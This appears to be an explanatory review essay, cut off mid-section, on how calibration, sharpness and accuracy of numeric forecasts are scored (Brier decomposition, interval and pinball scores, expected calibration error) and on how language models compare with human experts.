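# Numeric Judgement in Language Models and Human Experts: Calibration, Numeracy and What They Show About Reliability

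## What it means to judge a number well

Numeric judgement means estimating a quantity that nobody can yet look up, such as next year's inflation rate or the final cost of a bridge. Planners, doctors and economists do this routinely, and a useful estimate includes some indication of how far off it might be. People now also ask for such estimates from large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Whether these models judge numbers as well as specialists do is disputed. In some tests they match or beat people, while in others the ranges they give are far too narrow. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what counts as judging well, because a forecaster can do well by one standard and badly by another.

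### One quantity, three kinds of answer

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting, shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered a question about the population of Montréal in 2027. The model estimated about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" from about 4.52 to 4.96 million, and offered to redo the estimate if the user had meant the city proper. The offer matters because the city proper has far fewer people, so a forecaster who confused the two areas would miss by more than any uncertainty about births or migration could explain.

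The single figure, 4.76 million, is a point estimate, which doesn't show whether 4.6 million would be a surprise. The range is more informative, but GPT-5.1 attached no chance to it, and "plausible" might mean two chances in three or ninety-nine in a hundred. A prediction interval removes that ambiguity by giving a low value, a high value and a stated chance that the truth lies between them. If a forecaster puts 90% on the range from 4.52 to 4.96 million, the remaining 10% covers everything outside it, and forecasters usually split that evenly between the two sides.

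Quantiles give more detail than a single interval. A quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a given chance of falling below. An invented set for Montréal might put the 5th percentile at 4.52 million people, the 25th at 4.66, the 50th (the median) at 4.76, the 75th at 4.84 and the 95th at 4.96. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. The other three show that the forecaster sees a 50% chance of a figure between 4.66 and 4.84 million, and thinks the outcome could fall somewhat further below the median than above it.

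### Being right, and being right about how sure to be

Accuracy is how close an estimate comes to the truth. If the 2027 count comes to 4.70 million, the point estimate is off by 60,000, a little over 1%. Any claim about accuracy has to specify the measure, because different forecasters can come first on average error, the share of answers correct and an overall score.

The true value also fell inside the interval, but one forecast is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster is 90% confident in each of a set of claims, about 90% of them prove true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the limiting case of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of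 the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The usual check on the calibration of intervals is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. If a forecaster gives 90% intervals for the populations of a hundred cities, about ninety should contain the true value. If only sixty do, the intervals are too narrow, and if all hundred do, that suggests they are too wide. On the thousand questions that Qin and Andriushchenko set, the best of eleven models produced intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. But a forecaster can get full coverage by giving intervals too wide to be useful to a planner, such as "between zero and ten billion" for every city.

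Forecasts therefore also need to be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow their intervals are or how concentrated their probabilities. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts and so can be measured before the outcomes are known. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, and illustrate this with two imaginary weather forecasters. One uses everything known about today's atmosphere, and the other issues the same forecast every day, based on the long-run record. Both pass a standard test of calibration, but the first is more useful to anyone planning a day outdoors.

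For yes-or-no events, the corresponding idea is resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has good calibration but no resolution. Suppose someone else forecasts 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. That person is equally well calibrated but has higher resolution, which makes the forecasts far more useful.

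Many published comparisons report a single score for the whole forecast instead of coverage or calibration. The better ones use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Such a score combines calibration with accuracy, so a good score does not by itself show good calibration. Ranges for quantities, probabilities for yes-or-no events and combined scores are therefore different kinds of evidence, and doing better on one does not imply doing better on another.

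The failure that matters most for ranges is overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's estimate is right. It appears as intervals that are too narrow. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish it from overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) and overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than others). For example, a student who is certain that she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is overprecise about it. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth less than half the time.

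Questions of the form "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate being too sure of an answer from overrating one's chance of being right, because for such questions the two are the same. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own test of eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident, but the two kinds of overconfidence cannot be distinguished from these figures.

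### Where a model's confidence comes from

With a person, one asks. With a language model there are several places to look.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is also to ask for it, and take the percentage or interval the model states. This works for almost any question, and stated confidence is what users see. But the answer depends on the model's tendency to give round numbers and on the wording of the question. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A range with no stated probability, like GPT-5.1's "plausible range", can also cover fewer of the true values. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked a later model, GPT-5.4, for a range without specifying a probability, it covered 68% of true values; when they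 specified 90%, coverage rose to 75%.

Another source is the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of "C". Quantities are harder because a figure such as 4,760,000 may take several tokens, and the probability of the first token is not the probability of the whole figure. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that covering 300 possible airports this way would take between 300 and 900 runs of the model. Most commercial providers also reveal only the few most likely tokens. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by asking for answers as powers of ten. Each answer was then one short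 whole number, so they could build a range by including the most likely numbers until their total probability reached the required level.

The remaining method is to ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treat the spread of the answers as the model's uncertainty. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) draws 100 answers for each series of numbers it studies; the 5th and 95th percentiles of those answers would serve as a 90% interval. The intuition is that a confident model gives stable answers, but *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

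These methods can disagree widely. For one small model, GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues found that stated 90% intervals covered 63% of the true values, while those built from token probabilities covered 85%. However, the token-based intervals did worse at that level on a score that also penalizes width. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama-3.3-70B repeatedly had to name a single destination for a flight, and it named very few airports. When asked to write out a whole distribution, the same model spread its probability widely. The task concerned preferences rather than facts, but someone estimating a population from repeated answers alone could be misled in the same way.

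A single method of measuring confidence can give different results depending on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text that came before it when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of twenty pairings of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether stated confidence or token confidence looked better calibrated. They tested open models of modest size, so the numbers may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Still, the finding partly explains why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, and it means that calling a model well calibrated is incomplete without saying which confidence was measured and how.

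### Skill with numbers, or memory for them

If a model gives narrow 90% intervals for the populations of a hundred cities, and ninety of the intervals contain the true figure, two explanations come to mind.

The first is numeracy, the ability to understand, compare and reason with numbers, proportions and probabilities. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* adds the ability to attach meaning to numbers, such as noticing when a calculated answer is absurd. A numerate forecaster estimating a population might start from an old census, apply a sensible growth rate and widen the range for each year that has passed. Numeracy is also linked more directly to calibration. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) argue in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* that people who feel little difference between 50%, 60% and 70% will move up the probability scale too quickly and so express too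 much confidence. Among 213 Swedish adults, those who were more numerate were better calibrated.

The other explanation is memorisation, meaning that the model produces the answer because that answer, or a close equivalent, appeared in its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation more strictly, as near-exact retrieval of text the model has encountered before, which tends to fail when the wording changes more than slightly. The paper also warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. Recall also varies in precision. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, cite a model that correctly reported Anna Sawai's Emmy award but dated the ceremony a week late. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic figures essentially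 verbatim, even when instructed to ignore them. Memorisation is one form of leakage, which is any way the answer to a test question reaches the model before it responds. Another is a search tool returning an article written after the event.

When a population figure is already published, either skill or memory could explain a narrow range that contains the true value. Only skill should carry over to quantities that nobody has published. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) therefore asks about values from after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end, so that the model has to extrapolate. This helps a great deal, but it may not completely separate skill from memory, because a model can rely heavily on a projection it remembers. GPT-5.1, for example, described the low end of its Montréal range as "aligned with ISQ-style decline", apparently a reference to projections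 by Québec's statistical institute.

### Better than whom?

This literature uses "expert" for two kinds of people: specialists in a subject, which is the proper meaning, and skilled forecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record whatever the subject. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a survey about COVID-19, defined experts by occupation, as epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians. They did not have to show any skill at prediction to qualify. Skilled forecasters include "superforecasters", the top performers in forecasting tournaments, and the Pro forecasters of the prediction platform Metaculus. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models had overtaken a human crowd but not a group of "experts", meaning skilled forecasters. The result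 does not show how the same models would compare with subject specialists, such as demographers on a question about Montréal.

Recchia and colleagues also compared their specialists with the most numerate quarter of the laypeople, and the specialists were still more accurate and better calibrated. This suggests that subject knowledge helps in addition to numeracy. The two can't be fully separated, though, because statisticians and modellers, who presumably had both, made up a large part of the expert group.

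It also matters whether the comparison is with one judge or many. To pool their respondents, Recchia and colleagues converted each person's range into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions. This can reduce overprecision. If ten people give narrow ranges in ten different places, the pooled range is wide and may contain a true value that nine of them missed. A group can therefore be well calibrated even when almost none of its members are, so a model that beats the typical specialist may still do worse than a panel.

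Decision-makers also often get specialists' numbers through panels. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numeric estimates and their uncertainty from specialists, typically where data are scarce. Researchers have proposed using language models in place of the specialists. Some early evidence is discouraging. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

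The dispute comes down to three questions. Are language models better calibrated than experts on the same quantities and under the same rules? If they are, does the advantage come from skill with numbers, from recall, or from how developers train the models and how users prompt them and pool their answers? And what would the answers mean for a decision-maker who must use a model's record on past questions to judge how far to trust the next range it gives?

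## How scores separate calibration from accuracy

Answering these questions requires separating combined scores into their parts. This is easiest with the Brier score, the usual score for yes-or-no events, because it can be split exactly. Scores for ranges build on the same ideas.

### The Brier score and its three parts

For each event the forecaster states a probability p. The outcome o counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

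Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the gap makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has chance q but reports p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. A score based on the plain gap would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

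*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same rearrangement to a whole record of forecasts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let w be the group's share of the record, p its stated probability, f the frequency with which its events happened, and m the frequency of events in the whole record. Then:

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − m)² + m(1 − m)

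In words, the score is calibration error minus resolution plus outcome uncertainty. Calibration error is zero when events happen exactly as often as the forecaster said they would. Resolution grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions, so the forecaster cannot change it. A. H. Murphy published this split in 1973. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

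Suppose a city is planning many building projects of two recognisable kinds, in equal numbers. Projects of one kind go over budget 80% of the time, and projects of the other kind 20% of the time. Overall, half of them go over. Here is how four forecasters would score:

| Stated chance for the two kinds | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
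| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the city tell one project from another. The one who says 90% and 10% is overconfident in both directions but has a much better score, because distinguishing the two kinds of project improves it by 0.09 and the overconfidence worsens it by only 0.01. If a paper reported only Brier scores, the miscalibrated forecaster would rank well ahead.

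Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that each term is a difference between two scores. Calibration error is how much the forecaster's score would fall if someone replaced every stated probability with the frequency that followed it, here 0.17 − 0.16. Resolution is how much lower those corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast at the overall frequency, here 0.25 − 0.16. Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. The table's worst forecaster, who has the two kinds of project the wrong way round, would score 0.16 if someone swapped the numbers, but no such correction would help the forecaster who always says 50%. Correction also needs a long record on similar questions, which someone with a single forecast doesn't have.

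Calibration can still matter more than the overall score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that a forecast can have better calibration but a worse Brier score, and argues that calibration is crucial for decision-makers who care about risk. Suppose the city approves only projects with a stated overrun risk of 10% or less. If it relies on the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, the projects it approves will overrun at twice that rate. If it relies on the forecaster who always says 50%, it will approve nothing, so it will reject good projects but never take on more risk than it chose to accept.

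A proper score can also hide miscalibration completely. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, imagines an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses. The expert gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, which is 0.25 under the Brier score. Splitting the Brier score into its components distinguishes the two cases, because the whole 0.25 is outcome uncertainty after 50 heads and calibration error after 100.

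### What counts as a good Brier score

The outcome uncertainty makes raw Brier scores hard to interpret. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than the best forecaster in the table above. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A model's score on this year's questions, for example, can't be compared directly with an expert's score on last year's.

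A useful baseline for any set of questions is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of the outcome. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. Because the outcomes were lopsided, always forecasting their actual frequency would have scored better, at 0.216. Four Claude models beat both baselines, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than the 50% forecast but worse than the frequency forecast.

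The baseline in this test is a little harsh, since nobody knew the frequency in advance. But the test may also make the models look better than they are. Li and colleagues list training cut-offs after the end of June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, so some of the answers could have been in their training data. The exception, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, 0.183.

A skill score is the share of the baseline's error that a forecaster removes. For Opus 4.1 it is 1 − 0.183/0.216, or about 15%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit from misreporting one's probabilities becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

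Market prices are a tougher baseline than a constant forecast because traders have already separated likely events from unlikely ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, applies Murphy's split to the difference between an agent's score and the market's. When both forecast the same questions, the outcome uncertainty cancels, so an agent can beat the market only through better resolution, better calibration or both. An efficient market is already close to calibrated, which leaves little room to improve on its calibration, so an agent that beats it has probably done so through better resolution. The agent's own calibration error reduces any advantage it has in resolution.

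### Scoring a range

Wider intervals contain the true answer more often. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore hit the 90% coverage target exactly by giving infinitely wide intervals on nine questions out of ten and an impossible interval, such as a population between −2 and −1, on the tenth.

The Winkler interval score closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. Take an interval from l to u with a stated chance of 1 − α, so that α is 0.10 for a 90% interval:

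Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer end, if it falls outside)

A lower score is again better, and for a 90% interval, each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. If a forecaster raises the upper end by one person, the extra width adds one to the score, but the smaller miss subtracts 20 whenever the true value lies above the interval. The two effects balance on average when the chance of a value above the interval is 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so forecasters get the best expected score by honestly reporting an interval that they think leaves a 5% chance on each side.

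The Montréal example shows the trade-off. Suppose again that the 2027 count comes to 4.70 million, and compare three 90% intervals:

| Interval (millions) | Width | Miss | Interval score | Logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.74 to 4.78 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 840,000 | 0.178 |
| 4.40 to 5.10 | 700,000 | none | 700,000 | 0.148 |
| 4.52 to 4.96 | 440,000 | none | 440,000 | 0.093 |

The narrow interval misses by only 40,000 people, under 1% of the population, but the penalty of 800,000 gives it a worse score than an interval more than seventeen times as wide. Had it missed by 30,000, it would have scored 640,000 and beaten the wide interval without containing the true value. An interval from zero to ten billion would also contain the true value, but it would score ten billion.

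Coverage and average width can both fail to identify the best prediction intervals. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series that is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three methods of setting 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. Intervals taken from the true distribution at each step had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55 (with the sign reversed so that lower is better). Using the same interval at every step gave an average width of 5.45 and a score of 16.09. A method designed to minimise average width reduced the width to 3.79, but scored worse than the true distribution, at 10.64, because its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

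When questions come in different units, those with the largest numbers can dominate the average of the plain interval score. The test by Qin and Andriushchenko includes the death toll of an air crash (260) and a silver shortfall in millions of ounces (117.6), and a single question about a national population would outweigh both. They therefore take the logarithm of the two ends of the interval and of the true value before applying the formula, and call the average the mean log interval score. On this scale only ratios matter, so an interval from 90 to 110 has the same width as one from 9 million to 11 million. If the true value lies outside a 90% interval by a factor of two, the miss adds about 14 to the score, whatever the quantity.

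A model can have better coverage than another but a worse log score. GPT-5.4 covered slightly more true values than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better log score because its intervals were tighter around the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered only 68.0% despite its wide intervals, which suggests that some of them were centred too far from the true values.

Taking logarithms of forecasts and outcomes leaves a proper score proper, but it changes which errors are penalised most. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors on the log scale are close to percentage errors. If 100 people fall ill, forecasts of 50 and 200 are equally bad on the log scale, while on the ordinary scale the forecast of 200 is twice as bad. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub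 on the log scale, the ranking of the forecasting models changed. Missing the start of an upswing counted for more, and missing the downturn after a peak counted for less. Neither ranking is correct for every purpose, because hospital planners who must find beds need the number of patients, while an epidemiologist studying the growth rate needs ratios. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added one to every count. A test that includes negative growth rates would need a different remedy.

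### From quantiles to a whole distribution

When a forecaster gives several quantiles, pinball loss scores them one at a time. For a quantile q at level τ (0.95 for the 95th percentile) and a true value y, the loss is:

- τ × (y − q) if the true value is above the quantile
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the true value is below it

The invented forecast for Montréal put the 95th percentile at 4.96 million. The count of 4.70 million is 260,000 below that, so the loss is 0.05 × 260,000, or 13,000. If the count had been 260,000 above the percentile, the loss would have been 247,000, nineteen times as much, because the forecaster had given values above the percentile only a 5% chance. The interval score is 20 times the sum of the losses for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Those losses are 9,000 and 13,000, which gives 440,000, the score in the table above.

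For the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the losses are 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000. Twice the average of all five losses is 38,800. This is the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) recommends for forecasts of this kind. The score is in the units of the question, here people. With only a median, it would equal the ordinary error of 60,000. Giving a sensible spread around the median lowers the score when the median is off, but keeps it above zero even when the median is exactly right.

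With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the entire distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the quantity will be at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. At any single threshold, say 4.8 million people, the squared gap is the Brier score for the event "at most 4.8 million". The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. A forecaster can therefore do well on the Brier score at the few thresholds a question-writer chose but less well on the CRPS, which also includes all the others.

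A model can do better on these scores even when its coverage is further from the target. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models that forecast flu one week ahead in the 2016–17 season. The 80% intervals covered 88% of the outcomes for SARIMA and 100% for KCDE, so KCDE was further from the 80% target. Yet KCDE had the better weighted interval score (0.25 percentage points against 0.35). Its intervals were about as wide as SARIMA's on average, so its advantage came from smaller penalties for outcomes that fell outside the intervals.

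Some tests use the logarithmic score instead, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the value that occurred. The two scores can rank forecasts in opposite orders when a forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues imagine a hospital that turns out to need 190 beds. One forecast is centred on 60 beds and fairly spread out, and the other is centred on 80 and narrower. The forecast centred on 60 has the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. But the one centred on 80 was nearer, so it has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other, so nearness seems the more useful standard here.

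### Expected calibration error

Studies of language models mostly measure calibration by itself, with the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin, the gap is the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

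Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

In the building example, it is 0 for the forecaster who always says 50% and 0.10 for the one who says 90% and 10%. The calibration term in the Brier score is 0.01 for the second forecaster because it squares the gap, so the two measures should be reported in separate columns.

Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time on a set of science questions, with an average confidence of 83%. On a set of true-or-false questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 99%. Both had a calibration error of 0.15, but a user would want to trust o3's answers more than its confidence suggested, and Gemini's less. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence,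 which is average confidence minus the share of answers that were correct.

The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 62% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 68%, of which 60 are right. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average confidence of 65% and 65% correct, so the error is zero. Splitting that bin at 65% raises the error to 0.08. Binning also affects the Brier split because, as Siegert explains, the usual three terms need not add up to the score when the forecasts within a bin differ.

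Finer bins introduce another error because each bin holds fewer answers. Chance raises the share of correct answers in some bins and lowers it in others, and since the measure ignores direction, these errors add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the resulting bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give better estimates than bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the bias also depends on a model's accuracy. In its tests of image classifiers, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

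Small tests have the same problem. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an experiment that drew repeated samples from one set of 771 items. The average calibration error fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 probably understates how much results would vary between independent tests of 500 items, since samples of that size from a pool of 771 overlap heavily.

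Language models make the problem worse by using so few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Those answers account for roughly 0.14 of its calibration error of 0.15. The rest of its scale was nearly empty, so the measure reveals little about how often an answer of 60 or 70 would be right.

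Many papers also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this measures ranking, not calibration. A model that gave 51% to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be badly calibrated. AUROC is closer to resolution than to calibration.

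### How many questions a test needs

A forecaster whose 90% intervals really do contain the truth 90% of the time will seldom score exactly 90% on a given test. If the questions are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for coverage c on n questions is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

At a true coverage of 90%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for 21 questions and about 2 points for 1,000. For the small test, that margin extends past 100%, which coverage can't exceed, so it helps to calculate the probability of each count directly. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would contain all 21 true values about 11% of the time, and 16 or fewer (76% or less) about 5% of the time. Coverage of 80% on 21 questions is therefore weak evidence of overprecision, and coverage of 100% is weak evidence of excessive caution.

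By this standard, the shortfall in Qin and Andriushchenko's test is real. The best model reached 79.1% on 1,000 questions, which is almost 11 points below the target, a gap several times the margin. The 0.7-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 amounts to seven questions and could easily be due to chance.

The formula understates the uncertainty when questions share a cause. If 50 questions concern prices in different countries and one oil shock moves them all, a forecaster who didn't foresee the shock may miss most of the questions. The test then contains far fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to an expert who answers 21 questions about one subject.

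### LifeEval: equal accuracy, unequal calibration

Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that avoids part of this problem. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, one question concerns an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a margin of 5 years.

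No particular man stands behind the question. Michael and colleagues instead calculated the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, the calculation is:

true probability = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of dying at age i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

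The chance of surviving from the current age to age i is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between. The model's score on a question is this true probability, and calibration compares it with the model's stated confidence. Luck in the outcomes does not affect the comparison, because it uses a probability rather than one man's death. The highest possible average score is 56.8%, which a forecaster would get by naming the best possible age every time, since even perfect knowledge of the tables leaves most individual deaths uncertain.

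Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 took the test, five of them reasoning models and six chat models:

| | Mean score | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| Ceiling | 56.8% | | |

The chat models guessed almost as well as the reasoning models, but their calibration error was four times as large. Most of the small difference in score comes from one chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 48.4%. Without it, the chat models would average 53.6%, with about the same calibration error. Claude Haiku 3 shows the contrast best. It scored 53.0%, close to the reasoning models' average, but its mean confidence was 79.8%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probability much more closely from question to question, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for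 the chat models.

Accuracy was nearly tied partly because of the test's design. The best age to guess stays the same until the person in the question is fairly old, so any model with a rough estimate of how long Americans live will score close to the maximum. LifeEval is therefore good for isolating confidence but poor for comparing the models' knowledge. It also fixes the width of the range in advance and has the model give only a probability, so its results are evidence about probabilities for yes-or-no events. A model that did well might still set its own intervals badly. Averages over the whole test also hide the hard-easy effect, a pattern familiar from human judgement, in which the models were overconfident at the 1-year margin and underconfident at 20 years.

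Some of the reasoning models may have benefited from recalling the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the models under test, check the written reasoning for signs that a model was using specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose calibration error of 0.040 was close to the group's average. Recall therefore can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, although it could explain a good part of it for the three models with the most signs of recall. Comparing only the answers without such signs doesn't show much, because at most 45 questions remain for each of those three.

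## How well calibrated human experts are

Much of the evidence that people give overly narrow ranges comes from students answering trivia questions. A fair comparison with language models needs evidence about specialists judging quantities in their own field. It also has to account for the form of the question, which can make the same person look well or badly calibrated.

### Ranges for trivia questions

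Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People gave a low and a high estimate, and were supposed to be, say, 80% sure that the answer lay between the two. Far fewer than 80% of the answers did. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were.

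Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in how wide people make their intervals. Suppose a person's errors follow a bell curve, and half of their 80% intervals are 0.5 times the correct width while the rest are 1.5 times. The narrow intervals will contain the truth about 48% of the time and the wide ones about 95%, so overall coverage is about 71%, even though the average width is right. Soll and Klayman found that this inconsistency could cause some overconfidence, but the main cause was that the intervals were systematically too narrow for what people knew. Some were only 40% of the width they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, 90% intervals that narrow would contain the truth 49% of the time, close to Moore and Healy's figure of less than half for people in general.

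The format of the question made a large difference. People were most overprecise when they gave a range in one step, and less so when they answered separate questions about the low and the high end. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reported that the overconfidence almost vanished when people who had produced intervals were then asked for the probability that those same intervals contained the answer. Someone might give 1780 to 1800 as a 90% range for the balloon flight and then, when asked, put the chance of a date in that range at only 50%. People would therefore probably look better on a test like LifeEval, which fixes the width of the range and asks for a best guess and a probability, than on one that asks them to set the width themselves.

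Haran developed a related remedy in a doctoral dissertation. Respondents give a probability for each of a set of bins that cover all possible values, so they cannot ignore the extremes. This method reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it.

### Specialists on their own subject

Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily improve coverage. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half of the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Everyone gave 90% intervals, with instructions to expect about four misses in 40.

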